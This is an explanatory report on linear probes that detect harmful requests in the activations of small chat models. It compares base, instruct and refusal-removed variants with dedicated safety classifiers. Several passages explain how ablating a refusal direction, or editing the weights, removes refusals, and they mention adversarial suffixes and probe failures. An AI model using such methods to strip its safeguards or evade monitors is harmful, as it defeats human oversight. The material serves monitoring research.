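# Harmfulness representations in small chat models and how they change with scale

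## What is being asked, and how activations are measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), which produces a base model. A base model mostly just continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Further training turns it into an instruct model, also called a chat model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation. This training usually includes safety fine-tuning, which teaches the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the intended result as a model that helps with innocuous requests and refuses harmful ones.

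A chat model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into a prediction. In small chat models, these numbers differ between harmful and harmless requests, often regularly enough for a simple linear rule to tell the two kinds apart. A developer could use such a rule as a monitor with almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. The rule may also help diagnose why a model complied with a dangerous request. The model may not have distinguished the request internally from a harmless one, or it may have done so and still not refused. These two failures need different fixes, and Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that we can't tell them apart from the model's output alone.

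### The residual stream and the chat template

Almost every current chat model is a transformer, a stack of layers that process all the tokens of a prompt. For each token the transformer keeps one vector, a list of d numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, write the update at layer ℓ as

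h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h′(ℓ) is the sum of the first two terms. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. The formula leaves out a normalisation step. Expanding it across layers gives the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so an experimenter can record this sum after any layer.

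The width d is 896 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It is 1,152 in Google's Gemma-3 and 2,048 in Meta's Llama-3.2, at about 1 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, so a 20-token request produces 480 vectors of 896 numbers each. Getting one vector per request requires choosing a layer and a rule for selecting or combining the tokens' vectors.

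The most common rule takes the activation at the last token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one that the whole prompt can influence. Another rule, max-pooling, takes the largest value of each of the d coordinates across all tokens. Chat models take their input in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that open and close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The markers after the request are called post-instruction tokens, and Arditi and colleagues focus on them because they lie between the complete request and the first word of the reply. Base models have no chat template, so a comparison of base and instruct models has to use either the bare text of the request or a template that the base model wasn't trained on.

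### Four claims that can come apart

"The model represents harmfulness" can mean any of these:

1. The signal is present. A linear rule can recover from the activations whether a request is harmful.
2. Safety fine-tuning created the signal, which is missing from the base model or much weaker there.
3. The signal tracks harm and not wording.
4. The model's behaviour depends on the signal, so that changing it changes what the model refuses.

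Evidence that a model represents harmfulness is easy to get and easy to mistake for evidence about other questions, such as where the representation came from. Pretraining text is full of crime reports, warnings and heated forum threads, so a base model could learn to distinguish harmful from harmless content before anyone trains it to refuse. The obvious test is to look for the signal in the base model too. Even a positive result there needs a baseline, because *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that a classifier can decode a significant amount of information from random features. Some of the classifier's success therefore comes from the text itself, regardless of what the network has learned.

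Wording is the harder problem. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), which studies how to detect test questions that have leaked into training data, notes that a classifier trained to separate two sets of items "will use anything that separates them". In several benchmarks from that field, the two sets came from different dates and differed so much in topic and style that a classifier scored well without access to the language model. Harm datasets can have the same problem because different people typically write the harmful and harmless prompts, for different purposes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that the words alone predict the label in many public safety datasets. It addresses this with minimal pairs, in which two examples differ only in the words that decide the label.

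A classifier can also extract a property that the network doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) included tests on synthetic tasks for which a given property was irrelevant, and classifiers still extracted that property from the network's representations with high accuracy. Barez and colleagues mention that this can happen when earlier processing leaves behind information that no later layer uses. To show that the network uses a property, an experimenter has to intervene on the activations and observe the effect on the output.

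Failure to find a harmfulness signal is weak evidence that the model lacks one, because the information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that no linear rule can detect. A signal may also govern behaviour without representing harm. For example, a model that refused every prompt containing the word "bomb" would depend on an internal signal for that word, whether or not the prompt was harmful.

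### Probes, directions and interventions

Write x for the activation vector of one request at one layer, after some choice of token rule. A linear probe computes

s(x) = w·x + b

that is, a weighted sum of the d coordinates plus a constant, and classifies the request as harmful when s(x) is above zero. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. Training picks the d weights in w and the constant b to fit labelled examples, while the language model itself stays fixed. The simpler of the two probes in Wu and Wei's experiments is of this kind: logistic regression on the last token, with a penalty on large weights. A property is linearly accessible if a probe like this recovers it on prompts that played no part in its training. Researchers could use a more flexible classifier, but a flexible classifier may work out the answer for itself from raw patterns in the input,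 and its success then says little about the representation.

An even simpler method subtracts one average from another. With μ(harmful) and μ(harmless) for the average activations of the two classes, the mean-difference direction, scaled to length one, is

r = (μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)) / ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖

and a request's score is the projection x·r. If both classes scatter equally in all directions around their averages, this is also the best linear direction for telling them apart. Real activations scatter unevenly, so a direction that some optimiser has tuned can do somewhat better.

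The subtraction yields a candidate, and what to call it depends on the test it passes. A harmfulness direction is one along which harmful and harmless requests score differently. A refusal direction has to do more: removing it suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal, as Arditi and colleagues found for one direction in each of thirteen chat models. Two operations carry out that test. Directional ablation removes an activation's component along the unit vector r:

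x′ = x − (x·r)r

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful requests have activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two harmless ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1). Their difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful requests score 7.2 and 6.8 along r, and the harmless ones score 2.2 and 1.8. A threshold of 4.5, halfway between the two classes' average scores, classifies all four correctly. The equivalent linear probe has w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −4.5.

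Ablation removes each vector's component along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The harmful request at (4, 6) moves to (4, 6) − 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24). The harmless one at (1, 2) moves to (1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (−0.32, 0.24). The other two both move to (1.92, −1.44). The vectors no longer differ between harmful and harmless requests, so no behaviour can rely on that difference at this point in the network. Steering with α = 5 moves the harmless request from (1, 2) to (4, 6), the original position of the harmful request. If refusal depends on this direction, the model should now refuse the harmless request.

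The example also exposes a weakness in plain ablation. Every ablated activation scores 0 along r, but ordinary harmless requests score about 2, so ablation has moved them too, to a place where no normal request lies. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object to treating zero as the level at which a concept is absent, since typical activations are often far from the origin. Their correction puts back the harmless average:

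x′ = x − (x·r)r + (μ(harmless)·r)r

Under this formula, (4, 6) goes to (0.88, 1.84), which scores 2, the typical harmless score. Adding a term αr steers from a known starting level, so one expression covers both ablation and steering. In one recurrent model (a network of a different design from the transformer), plain ablation produced gibberish, but ablation with this correction produced coherent text.

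If ablating a direction changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that the direction matters, although the ablation may also have disturbed other things represented along it. Finding no change is weaker evidence that the direction doesn't matter, as Barez and colleagues note, because the model may carry the same information along another route. A successful intervention also doesn't show whether other directions would have worked as well.

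Anyone with access to the weights can make the ablation permanent by editing them so that no component writes along the refusal direction. People who publish these refusal-removed variants online usually call them "abliterated".

### Why only held-out prompts count

The probe in the example sorted its four requests perfectly, but that is not evidence of anything. A hyperplane can separate d + 1 points in d dimensions under any labelling, even one chosen by coin toss, if the points are in general position, which here means that no single hyperplane contains them all. If each point is labelled +1 or −1, a w and b that make w·x + b equal the label at every point will split them correctly. This gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and b), and general position guarantees a solution. In the plane, for example, a straight line can divide any three points in any way, provided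 they are not all on one line. The same is not true of four points, because no line can separate the corners of a square when opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different ones.

Even the smallest model here has 896 dimensions, enough for a hyperplane to separate up to 897 points perfectly however they are labeled, barring accidents such as duplicate prompts. Llorente-Saguer fits directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, so some hyperplane would separate these 200 prompts even if the labels were assigned at random.

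The mean-difference direction has less freedom than a trained probe but does not escape the problem. Suppose 200 points come from a spherical normal distribution in 896 dimensions and a random draw puts half of them in each class. There is nothing to find. Yet a threshold halfway between the two class averages places about 98% of these points on the correct side, because each point has pulled its own class average a little towards itself. (Real activations are nowhere near spherical, so the exact figure does not carry over.)

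Experimenters fit and test a rule on separate sets of prompts because a rule that fitted only accidental patterns does no better than chance on new prompts, while one that found a real signal still works. Choosing a layer requires another separate set, because the best score among 24 layers on the test prompts would be partly luck. Llorente-Saguer uses 200 prompts to fit the direction, another 100 to choose the layer, and 1,420 more for evaluation. Wu and Wei train on up to a million labelled examples per task and keep a separate, fixed test set of 36,000 examples for each. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which an experimenter trains the same probe on random labels and reports how far accuracy on the real labels exceeds accuracy on the random ones.

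Testing on a different dataset is stricter than testing on new prompts from the same source, which share its style. Even this stricter test cannot rule out that the result depends on wording, because harmful requests from any source are likely to share vocabulary.

### Two measures of a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A direction that consistently ranks prompts backwards gets less than 0.5. For methods that have no labels to fix the sign, Llorente-Saguer flips such a direction and reports the result as "effective AUROC".

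The measure averages over all thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one, which must keep false alarms rare because most requests are harmless. TPR at 1% FPR (true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate) is the share of harmful prompts that the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR can differ by almost any amount. Suppose that of 100 harmless prompts, 98 score 0 and two score 5, while every harmful prompt scores 4. Each harmful prompt outranks 98 of the 100 harmless ones, so AUROC is 0.98. A threshold of 4 or lower would catch every harmful prompt but raise at least two false alarms, and a 1% FPR allows only one. The threshold therefore has to be above 5, where it catches no harmful prompts, so TPR at 1% FPR is 0.

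Real detectors do this in milder form. ShieldGemma, Google's 9-billion-parameter safety classifier, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Llorente-Saguer's evaluation prompts but a TPR at 1% FPR of 0.30, so it would have missed about 70% of the harmful prompts at that threshold. This stricter measure is also noisier, because the evaluation set has only 750 harmless prompts. One percent of them is seven or eight, so the threshold depends on the few harmless prompts that score highest.

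Wu and Wei use probe error (1 minus AUROC) to compare models of different sizes. Raising AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error, so a steady trend in the error can look like a plateau in AUROC.

### The prompts and the models

Five public datasets recur throughout the experiments:

- AdvBench: 520 direct harmful instructions.
- HarmBench: harmful requests for testing models and their defences; its standard set has 200.
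- JailbreakBench: 100 harmful goals, from a benchmark for attacks that try to get past a model's refusals.
- Alpaca: general-purpose instructions, which serve as the ordinary harmless class.
- XSTest: a test of exaggerated caution, with 250 harmless prompts that look harmful on the surface. A question about how to kill a computer process is the sort of thing meant.

Llorente-Saguer contrasts AdvBench with Alpaca, as do Marshall and colleagues. Arditi and colleagues do much the same but add HarmBench and two other harmful sets. If AdvBench and Alpaca also differ in style, all three studies share that confound, and their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

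"Small" here means 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The core evidence comes from models in that range, which Llorente-Saguer could run on a single laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The next size range is 2 to 14 billion, and a few experiments go as far as 72 billion. Larger models are also wider. Qwen2.5's width rises from 896 at 0.5 billion parameters to 3,584 at 7 billion, which makes a fixed number of training prompts easier to separate by chance. Wu and Wei cover the widest range of sizes in any one experiment, from 0.5 to 72 billion, but they probe only base models. Their results can show how the readability of a signal changes with size, but not what a chat model does with the signal.

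## A survey of twelve models between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters

In an April 2026 preprint, revised in May, the independent researcher Llorente-Saguer looked for the harmfulness signal in small base and chat models. The survey covers Qwen2.5 at 0.5 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 at 0.8 billion, both from Alibaba, and Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 at about 1 billion each. For each of these four families, it includes a base model, an instruct model and a refusal-removed variant, which makes twelve models. The refusal-removed variants came from huihui-ai, a group that publishes edited models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Llorente-Saguer gives no refusal rates for them, so we don't know how well the editing removed refusals.

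Base models have no chat template, so all twelve models in the main comparison receive the bare text of each prompt, with max-pooling over its tokens. The directions are fitted on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and another 50 of each are used to choose the layer. The evaluation set has 670 harmful prompts (370 from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench, 100 from JailbreakBench) and 750 harmless ones (500 from Alpaca, 250 from XSTest). HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest are used only for evaluation.

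### A full stop that gives away the label

Every AdvBench prompt in the survey originally ended in a full stop, while only about one Alpaca prompt in a thousand had any final punctuation. A rule based only on final punctuation gets an AUROC above 0.99 on these two datasets. A probe could score just as well by detecting the full stop in the activations, and this would not show in its AUROC. Llorente-Saguer therefore strips final punctuation from all prompts before running the models. The held-out sources, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, are a second safeguard because their prompts never had final punctuation, so a full-stop rule could not have distinguished them from Alpaca prompts.

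An earlier paper by the same author, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), may have run into this problem. It used last-token activations from six models in the two Qwen families and separated AdvBench from XSTest with an AUROC of exactly 1.000 in all six. The AdvBench prompts sat suspiciously close together, which the paper tentatively attributed to their narrow template producing nearly identical last-token activations. If those prompts still had their full stops, the last token was the same in every one. One of the paper's simpler detectors, which scores a prompt by its angle to the average harmless prompt, got 0.91 to 0.95 on AdvBench against Alpaca, but a close equivalent in the later survey got only 0.55 to 0.64 on the same families. The survey also switched to max-pooling and chose its layers differently, so punctuation may not account for the whole drop.

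Artefacts like this also occur outside harm datasets. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but task format fully explained the result.

### How well the directions detect harm

The survey's simplest detector is the mean-difference direction. Its best one starts from there and then optimises the ranking itself. AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs, so it changes in jumps as the direction turns, which leaves an optimiser no slope to follow. Llorente-Saguer therefore maximises a smooth substitute:

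U(w) = average over all pairs (i, j) of σ(w·(xᵢ − xⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the activation of a harmful prompt, xⱼ is the activation of a harmless one, and σ is the logistic function. A pair contributes almost 1 if it is in the right order by a wide margin, and almost 0 if it is in the wrong order by a wide margin. With 100 prompts per class, there are 10,000 pairs. The optimiser takes at most 300 small steps and rescales w to length one after each one.

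Averaged over the twelve models, the optimised direction reaches an AUROC of 0.982 and a TPR at 1% FPR of 0.797, compared with 0.975 and 0.706 for the mean difference. (The preprint's list of contributions gives 0.982 as the AUROC of the mean difference, but the per-model results average to that figure only for the optimised direction.) The AUROCs are nearly the same, but at 1% FPR the optimised direction catches about 60 more of the 670 harmful prompts. The gain is largest where a few harmless prompts score high enough to overlap with the harmful ones. In Qwen2.5's instruct model, for example, optimising raises AUROC from 0.975 to 0.988 and TPR from 0.654 to 0.834. The TPR figures are rough, and the 95% interval for that 0.834 is 0.707 to 0.885.

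Llorente-Saguer also tried detectors that use no harm labels. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model rates a text, gets an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.67, so unusual text alone does not reliably distinguish harmful prompts. Random directions average 0.64, with a maximum of 0.74. Flipping the directions that rank backwards would raise the average above 0.5, but with this many prompts it would not bring it close to 0.64. The harmful and harmless sets must therefore differ broadly enough for an arbitrary direction to pick up some of the difference. Prompt length may be one such difference, because a longer prompt gives each coordinate more tokens from which to take its maximum. The survey does not control for length.

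The optimised direction, which was fitted to AdvBench, does worse on prompts from other sources, and the drop is again much clearer at the strict threshold than in AUROC. With Alpaca as the harmless set, AUROC is 0.992 on held-out AdvBench prompts, 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench. The corresponding TPRs at 1% FPR are 0.867, 0.596 and 0.650, so the direction misses 13% of harmful prompts from AdvBench and 40% from HarmBench. A direction that detected only AdvBench's writing style would do far worse on the new sources, where the lowest AUROC for any single model is 0.941.

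XSTest prompts are written to resemble harmful requests, yet they are easier to tell from harmful prompts than ordinary Alpaca instructions are. On HarmBench, AUROC is 0.979 against XSTest and 0.961 against Alpaca. This difference may partly reflect the form of the prompts rather than their meaning, because XSTest consists mostly of questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions.

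### Base, instruct and refusal-removed variants

The table gives AUROC and then TPR at 1% FPR for the optimised direction, fitted separately for each model.

| Family | Base | Instruct | Refusal-removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 0.987 / 0.836 | 0.988 / 0.834 | 0.981 / 0.718 |
| Qwen3.5 (0.8B) | 0.987 / 0.840 | 0.979 / 0.794 | 0.974 / 0.754 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 0.980 / 0.819 | 0.988 / 0.857 | 0.991 / 0.894 |
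| Gemma-3 (1B) | 0.970 / 0.713 | 0.981 / 0.766 | 0.980 / 0.742 |

In these four families, the signal is about as strong before safety fine-tuning as after it, so fine-tuning did not create it. Base models average 0.981 and instruct models 0.984, and no family varies by more than 0.013 across its three variants. Qwen3.5's instruct model scores slightly lower than its base model because its score comes from layer 22 and the base model's from layer 10, each chosen using the validation prompts. At layer 10, the mean difference scores 0.987 on both models.

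Removing the refusal direction does not remove the harmfulness signal either. The preprint puts the gap between refusal-removed and instruct models within 0.003 AUROC, which is true on average, but Qwen2.5 loses 0.007 and Qwen3.5 loses 0.005. Qwen2.5's TPR falls further, from 0.834 to 0.718, but the interval around the second figure runs from 0.455 to 0.840, so the drop is weak evidence of a real loss. Someone who hosts a refusal-removed model could still use its activations to flag harmful requests.

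Llorente-Saguer's April abstract concluded from these comparisons that models in general learn to represent harmful intent as part of understanding language, and that alignment then shapes how they respond to it without reorganising that representation. The revised abstract no longer makes this claim. The results fit the claim about learning reasonably well, but those from Gemma-3 are hard to reconcile with the claim about alignment.

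Scoring the instruct model's activations with a direction fitted on the base model lowers AUROC by at most 0.010 in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.2, where the base and instruct directions are 18°, 17° and 39° apart. In Gemma-3, the two directions are 73° apart, and using the base model's direction instead of the instruct model's own lowers AUROC from 0.979 to 0.922 and TPR at 1% FPR from 0.751 to 0.175. A monitor fitted on Gemma-3's base model would therefore miss most harmful prompts on its chat model at that false positive rate, but refitting it on 100 prompts per class restores the performance.

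The angle makes the change look larger than it is. If activations scattered equally in all directions and scores were normally distributed, a 73° rotation would leave only 29% (cos 73°) of the separation between the two classes, and AUROC would fall to about 0.72, much lower than the actual 0.922. Because activations scatter unevenly, two directions separated by a large angle can still rank prompts similarly.

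It is unclear why Gemma-3 differs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes fitted on base models in four families kept a similar AUROC on later chat and distilled versions, but the largest rotation in that study was 35°. The survey includes only one size of Gemma-3, and a direction estimated from 100 prompts per class is noisy. The direction in Gemma-3's refusal-removed variant is also rotated from the base model's, by 74°, but this is weak confirmation because huihui-ai made that variant from the instruct model.

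### Two directions for one distinction

The single harm direction described so far for each model should not be taken as the model's representation of harm. Llorente-Saguer shows why by reading the same activations in two ways, using the four instruct models with prompts in their chat templates. The first reading takes the last token, just before the reply begins. Arditi and colleagues use the same formula to compute their refusal direction from the tokens after the request, but they select it by its effect on refusals, while Llorente-Saguer selects only by how well a direction detects harm. The second reading max-pools over the tokens of the request.

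Both readings detect harmful prompts almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of about 0.99 each, but the two directions are 73° apart on average, from 63° in Gemma-3 to 78° in Qwen2.5. (The average is unrelated to Gemma-3's 73° turn between base and instruct.) For comparison, a random direction lies 86° to 89° from the mean difference in the survey's models.

Llorente-Saguer then ablates the last-token direction, r, from the activations and fits a new direction to what remains. The table shows AUROC before and after.

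| Instruct model | Last token | Max-pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.991 → 0.719 | 0.929 → 0.949 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.988 → 0.802 | 0.990 → 0.991 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.999 → 0.601 | 0.996 → 0.997 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.994 → 0.729 | 0.996 → 0.997 |

Removing the last-token direction r makes last-token detection much worse but max-pooled detection no worse. The angle between r and the max-pooled difference between class averages explains most of this. If such a difference has length 10 and lies 73° from r, its component along r has length 10 × cos 73° = 2.9, and removing it leaves a vector of length 10 × sin 73° = 9.6. In the four models, the max-pooled difference keeps 89% to 98% of its length.

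The fall in the last-token column is less informative than it looks. The direction that Llorente-Saguer removes there is itself the difference between the two class averages. Once it is gone, both classes have the same average on the fitting prompts, and no weighted sum of coordinates can pull those averages apart again. A new fit has only accidental patterns or differences in the shape of the two clouds to work with. (The preprint is also inconsistent about the size of the fall. It reports 0.813 for Llama-3.2 in one place and 0.601 in another, for what appears to be the same test.)

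The same objection applies to a further test, in which removing the max-pooled direction from max-pooled activations of the bare prompts cut AUROC to 0.598 on average. Llorente-Saguer takes this as evidence that the signal is concentrated along one axis. But detection would also fall to chance if a model stored the same information about harm in two coordinates, each with its own noise. The mean difference would point along the sum of the two coordinates, and removing it would leave only the difference between them, in which the harm signal cancels out and only noise remains.

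One reason to conclude that a probe finds a usable direction and not the feature the model computes with is that detection scores can't distinguish between the two candidates. Each works even on the other's activations, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

The network also never uses the max-pooled vector, because attention and the MLPs work on the tokens' own vectors. For example, if one token has the activation (3, 0) and another has (0, 4), max-pooling gives (3, 4), which matches neither token. A direction that separates pooled vectors summarizes activations across the prompt, and it is possible that no layer uses that direction.

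The best direction depends on the prompts, too. When both classes scatter in the same way, the best linear detector points along

Σ⁻¹(μ(harmful) − μ(harmless))

where Σ, the covariance matrix, describes that scatter. A different mix of prompts changes Σ, and with it the best direction, even though the model hasn't changed. And a direction can lose its signal while the information stays. *INSEP* (2026) describes a way to train Llama-3.2-1B so that the mean-difference direction separates the classes hardly better than chance, while other classifiers still tell them apart.

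It remains unclear what the two directions correspond to inside the model. Both could reflect the same feature, or the last-token direction could partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Llorente-Saguer cites earlier steering experiments that separated harmfulness from refusal in chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the survey includes no steering. The geometry makes it less surprising that removing refusal did little to weaken harm detection. The refusal-removed models lost a last-token direction, and the main comparison detects harm along a direction almost perpendicular to it.

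In all three Qwen2.5 variants, detection of harmfulness by projection falls below an AUROC of 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. In the same layers, a score based on the angle between the activation and a fitted direction stays above 0.95. The angle doesn't depend on the length of the activation vector, so projection may perform worse because these vectors vary greatly in length from prompt to prompt. An experimenter who tried only projection in these layers could have wrongly concluded that Qwen2.5 barely represents harm there.

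### Larger Qwen3.5 models

To test whether size matters, Llorente-Saguer repeated the mean-difference comparison on Qwen3.5 at 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. AUROC is roughly 0.98 to 0.99 for every variant at every size. For the instruct models, probe error (1 minus AUROC) falls steadily from 0.013 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.007, 0.006 and 0.005 at the larger sizes. The base models show no steady trend, with errors of 0.013, 0.014, 0.021 and 0.008 at the same four sizes.

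The lower score at 4 billion parameters probably reflects a poorly fitted direction rather than a weaker signal, because the instruct model's direction scores 0.990 on the 4-billion base model, while the base model's own direction scores only 0.979. With 100 fitting prompts per class, differences of this size could be due to chance. I would not infer a scaling law from four points in one family, but they do rule out a signal that fades as Qwen3.5 grows to 9 billion parameters.

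Directions also transfer between variants at every size. The preprint's main text reports that transfer lowers AUROC by at most 0.008, but an appendix gives 0.018. The per-model results support 0.008. The 0.018 figure matches the largest loss in TPR at 1% FPR outside the 4-billion model, which loses 0.094. The angle between the base and instruct directions barely changes with size, from 17° at the smallest to 16° at the largest. Gemma-3 would have been the more interesting family to test at several sizes, since a single size can't show whether its large rotation is specific to that model.

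### Comparison with dedicated safety classifiers

Most developers who screen prompts use a separate model trained for the purpose. Llorente-Saguer ran three of these models on the same evaluation set, along with Latent Guard, an existing detector that, like the survey's probe, uses the chat model's activations.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 0.996 |
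| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Optimised direction, last token with chat template | 0.993 | 0.908 |
| Optimised direction, max-pooled bare text | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 0.304 |

The last-token row averages the four instruct models, and the max-pooled row averages all twelve. The last-token row is the relevant one for developers, because a deployed chat model always has its template. Reading the last token of the bare text, without the template, gives a TPR of only 0.693.

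A direction with about a thousand coefficients thus comes close to matching an 8-billion-parameter classifier, but the comparison favors the direction because 870 of the 1,420 evaluation prompts come from AdvBench and Alpaca, the same datasets as the prompts used to fit it. When the harmful prompts come from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, the max-pooled direction detects 60% of harmful prompts at the strict threshold, compared with 94% for Llama Guard 3 and 100% for WildGuard. ShieldGemma's weak result comes mainly from XSTest. It detects 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones come from Alpaca, but only 15% to 31% when they come from XSTest.

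The main argument for the probe is its speed. It adds about 4 milliseconds when the chat model is already running, while a separate classifier takes 50 to 90, although the timings come from different graphics cards. This suggests using the probe as a first filter. If 100 out of 100,000 requests were harmful, the max-pooled probe at a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 80 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless requests. A slower classifier could then check roughly 1,080 requests instead of 100,000.

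### Limits of the survey

All the prompts are single messages in English that don't hide their purpose. Those from JailbreakBench are only its plain harmful goals, without any jailbreak attacks added. Llorente-Saguer did not test adversarial suffixes (strings that an attacker appends to get past a model's refusals) or conversations that turn harmful step by step, and says the linear account of harmfulness is most likely to fail under this kind of pressure.

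Language is another gap. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested English-trained probes on other languages in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It reports that the probes did worse in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts were hard to tell from harmful ones.

The TPR figures are somewhat optimistic even for plain English requests, because the survey sets the 1% threshold on the evaluation prompts themselves. A developer has to set the threshold beforehand on other data, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

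Finally, Llorente-Saguer performs all the removals on stored vectors and never alters a model's activations while it runs. The survey therefore cannot show whether refusal in any of the twelve models depends on the signal that the probes detect.

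## Whether probes read harm or wording

Stripping final punctuation removes one cue unrelated to harm, but others may remain because harmful and harmless datasets also differ in vocabulary, length and phrasing. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) argues that probes for harmful requests mostly learn such cues. Its experiments use chat models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, all larger than the twelve models in the survey, but the objection applies equally to small models.

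### Accuracy on unseen datasets

Wang and colleagues train a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, on the last token's activation at the last layer. When the training and test prompts come from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless, accuracy is above 98% for every model and dataset pair.

They then train a probe with Alpaca as the harmless class and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful class. They test it on three datasets not used in training: HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful, and Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions from Databricks. The table shows the percentage of each dataset that the probe flags as harmful. For Dolly, this is 100 minus the reported accuracy. A perfect probe would flag 0% of Dolly and 100% of the other two.

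| Chat model | Trained on BeaverTailsEval: Dolly / HarmBench / AdvBench | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions: Dolly / HarmBench / AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 15.4 / 29.5 / 34.2 | 9.4 / 7.5 / 11.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 20.8 / 16.5 / 21.7 | 10.2 / 0.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 14.0 / 29.0 / 41.7 | 5.8 / 7.5 / 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14.4 / 13.0 / 16.7 | 5.4 / 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 / 10.5 / 12.1 | 4.8 / 0.5 / 1.5 |
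| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.0 / 30.5 / 43.4 | 11.0 / 2.0 / 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.4 / 21.0 / 36.2 | 5.2 / 2.5 / 6.9 |

These probes scored between 98.8% and 100% on new prompts from their training sources. On unseen sources, the best probe detected 43% of AdvBench prompts, and the worst detected none of the HarmBench prompts.

Probes do no better on larger models. In Gemma-3 and Llama-3.1, the larger model's probe catches fewer harmful prompts than the smaller one's in all eight comparisons. Qwen2.5 is less regular, with the 72-billion model ahead of the 7-billion one but behind the 14-billion one in two comparisons out of four. One possible reason is that the training set stays the same size, at most about 800 prompts, while the activations get wider. More hyperplanes then fit the training prompts perfectly but classify prompts from elsewhere differently. In Wu and Wei's experiments, which use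 minimal pairs and far more labels, probe error falls as models grow.

### What one threshold can and cannot show

Every figure in the table depends on the threshold the classifier learned from its training sources. Suppose harmless prompts score 0, harmful training prompts score 4, and harmful prompts from a new source score 1. A threshold of 2 then misses every new harmful prompt, even though they all score higher than the harmless ones and AUROC is 1. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results can't rule out that the classifier still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones when its accuracy collapses.

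The Dolly figures limit how intact it can be. Let f be the share of Dolly prompts that a probe flags, and t the share of harmful prompts. If a probe flags a Dolly prompt and not a harmful one, it has ranked that pair in the wrong order, and this happens in f(1 − t) of all pairs. It has certainly ranked t(1 − f) of them correctly. The rest could go either way, so

t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

For the Llama-3.1 70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, f is 0.054 and t on HarmBench is 0.005, so AUROC against Dolly is between 0.005 and 0.946. The table is therefore compatible with anything from a terrible ranking to a fairly good one. It rules out an excellent ranking, because the upper limit never exceeds about 0.95 for any probe on either harmful dataset.

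The table puts an upper limit on TPR at 1% FPR. Every probe flags at least 4.8% of Dolly, so a threshold that flagged only 1% would have to be stricter and could not catch more harmful prompts than the table shows. On HarmBench, no probe could catch more than 30.5%. In nine of the fourteen cases, the probe flags a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. The probes may still rank prompts usefully, as the objection about thresholds suggests, but they would miss too many harmful prompts to work as monitors.

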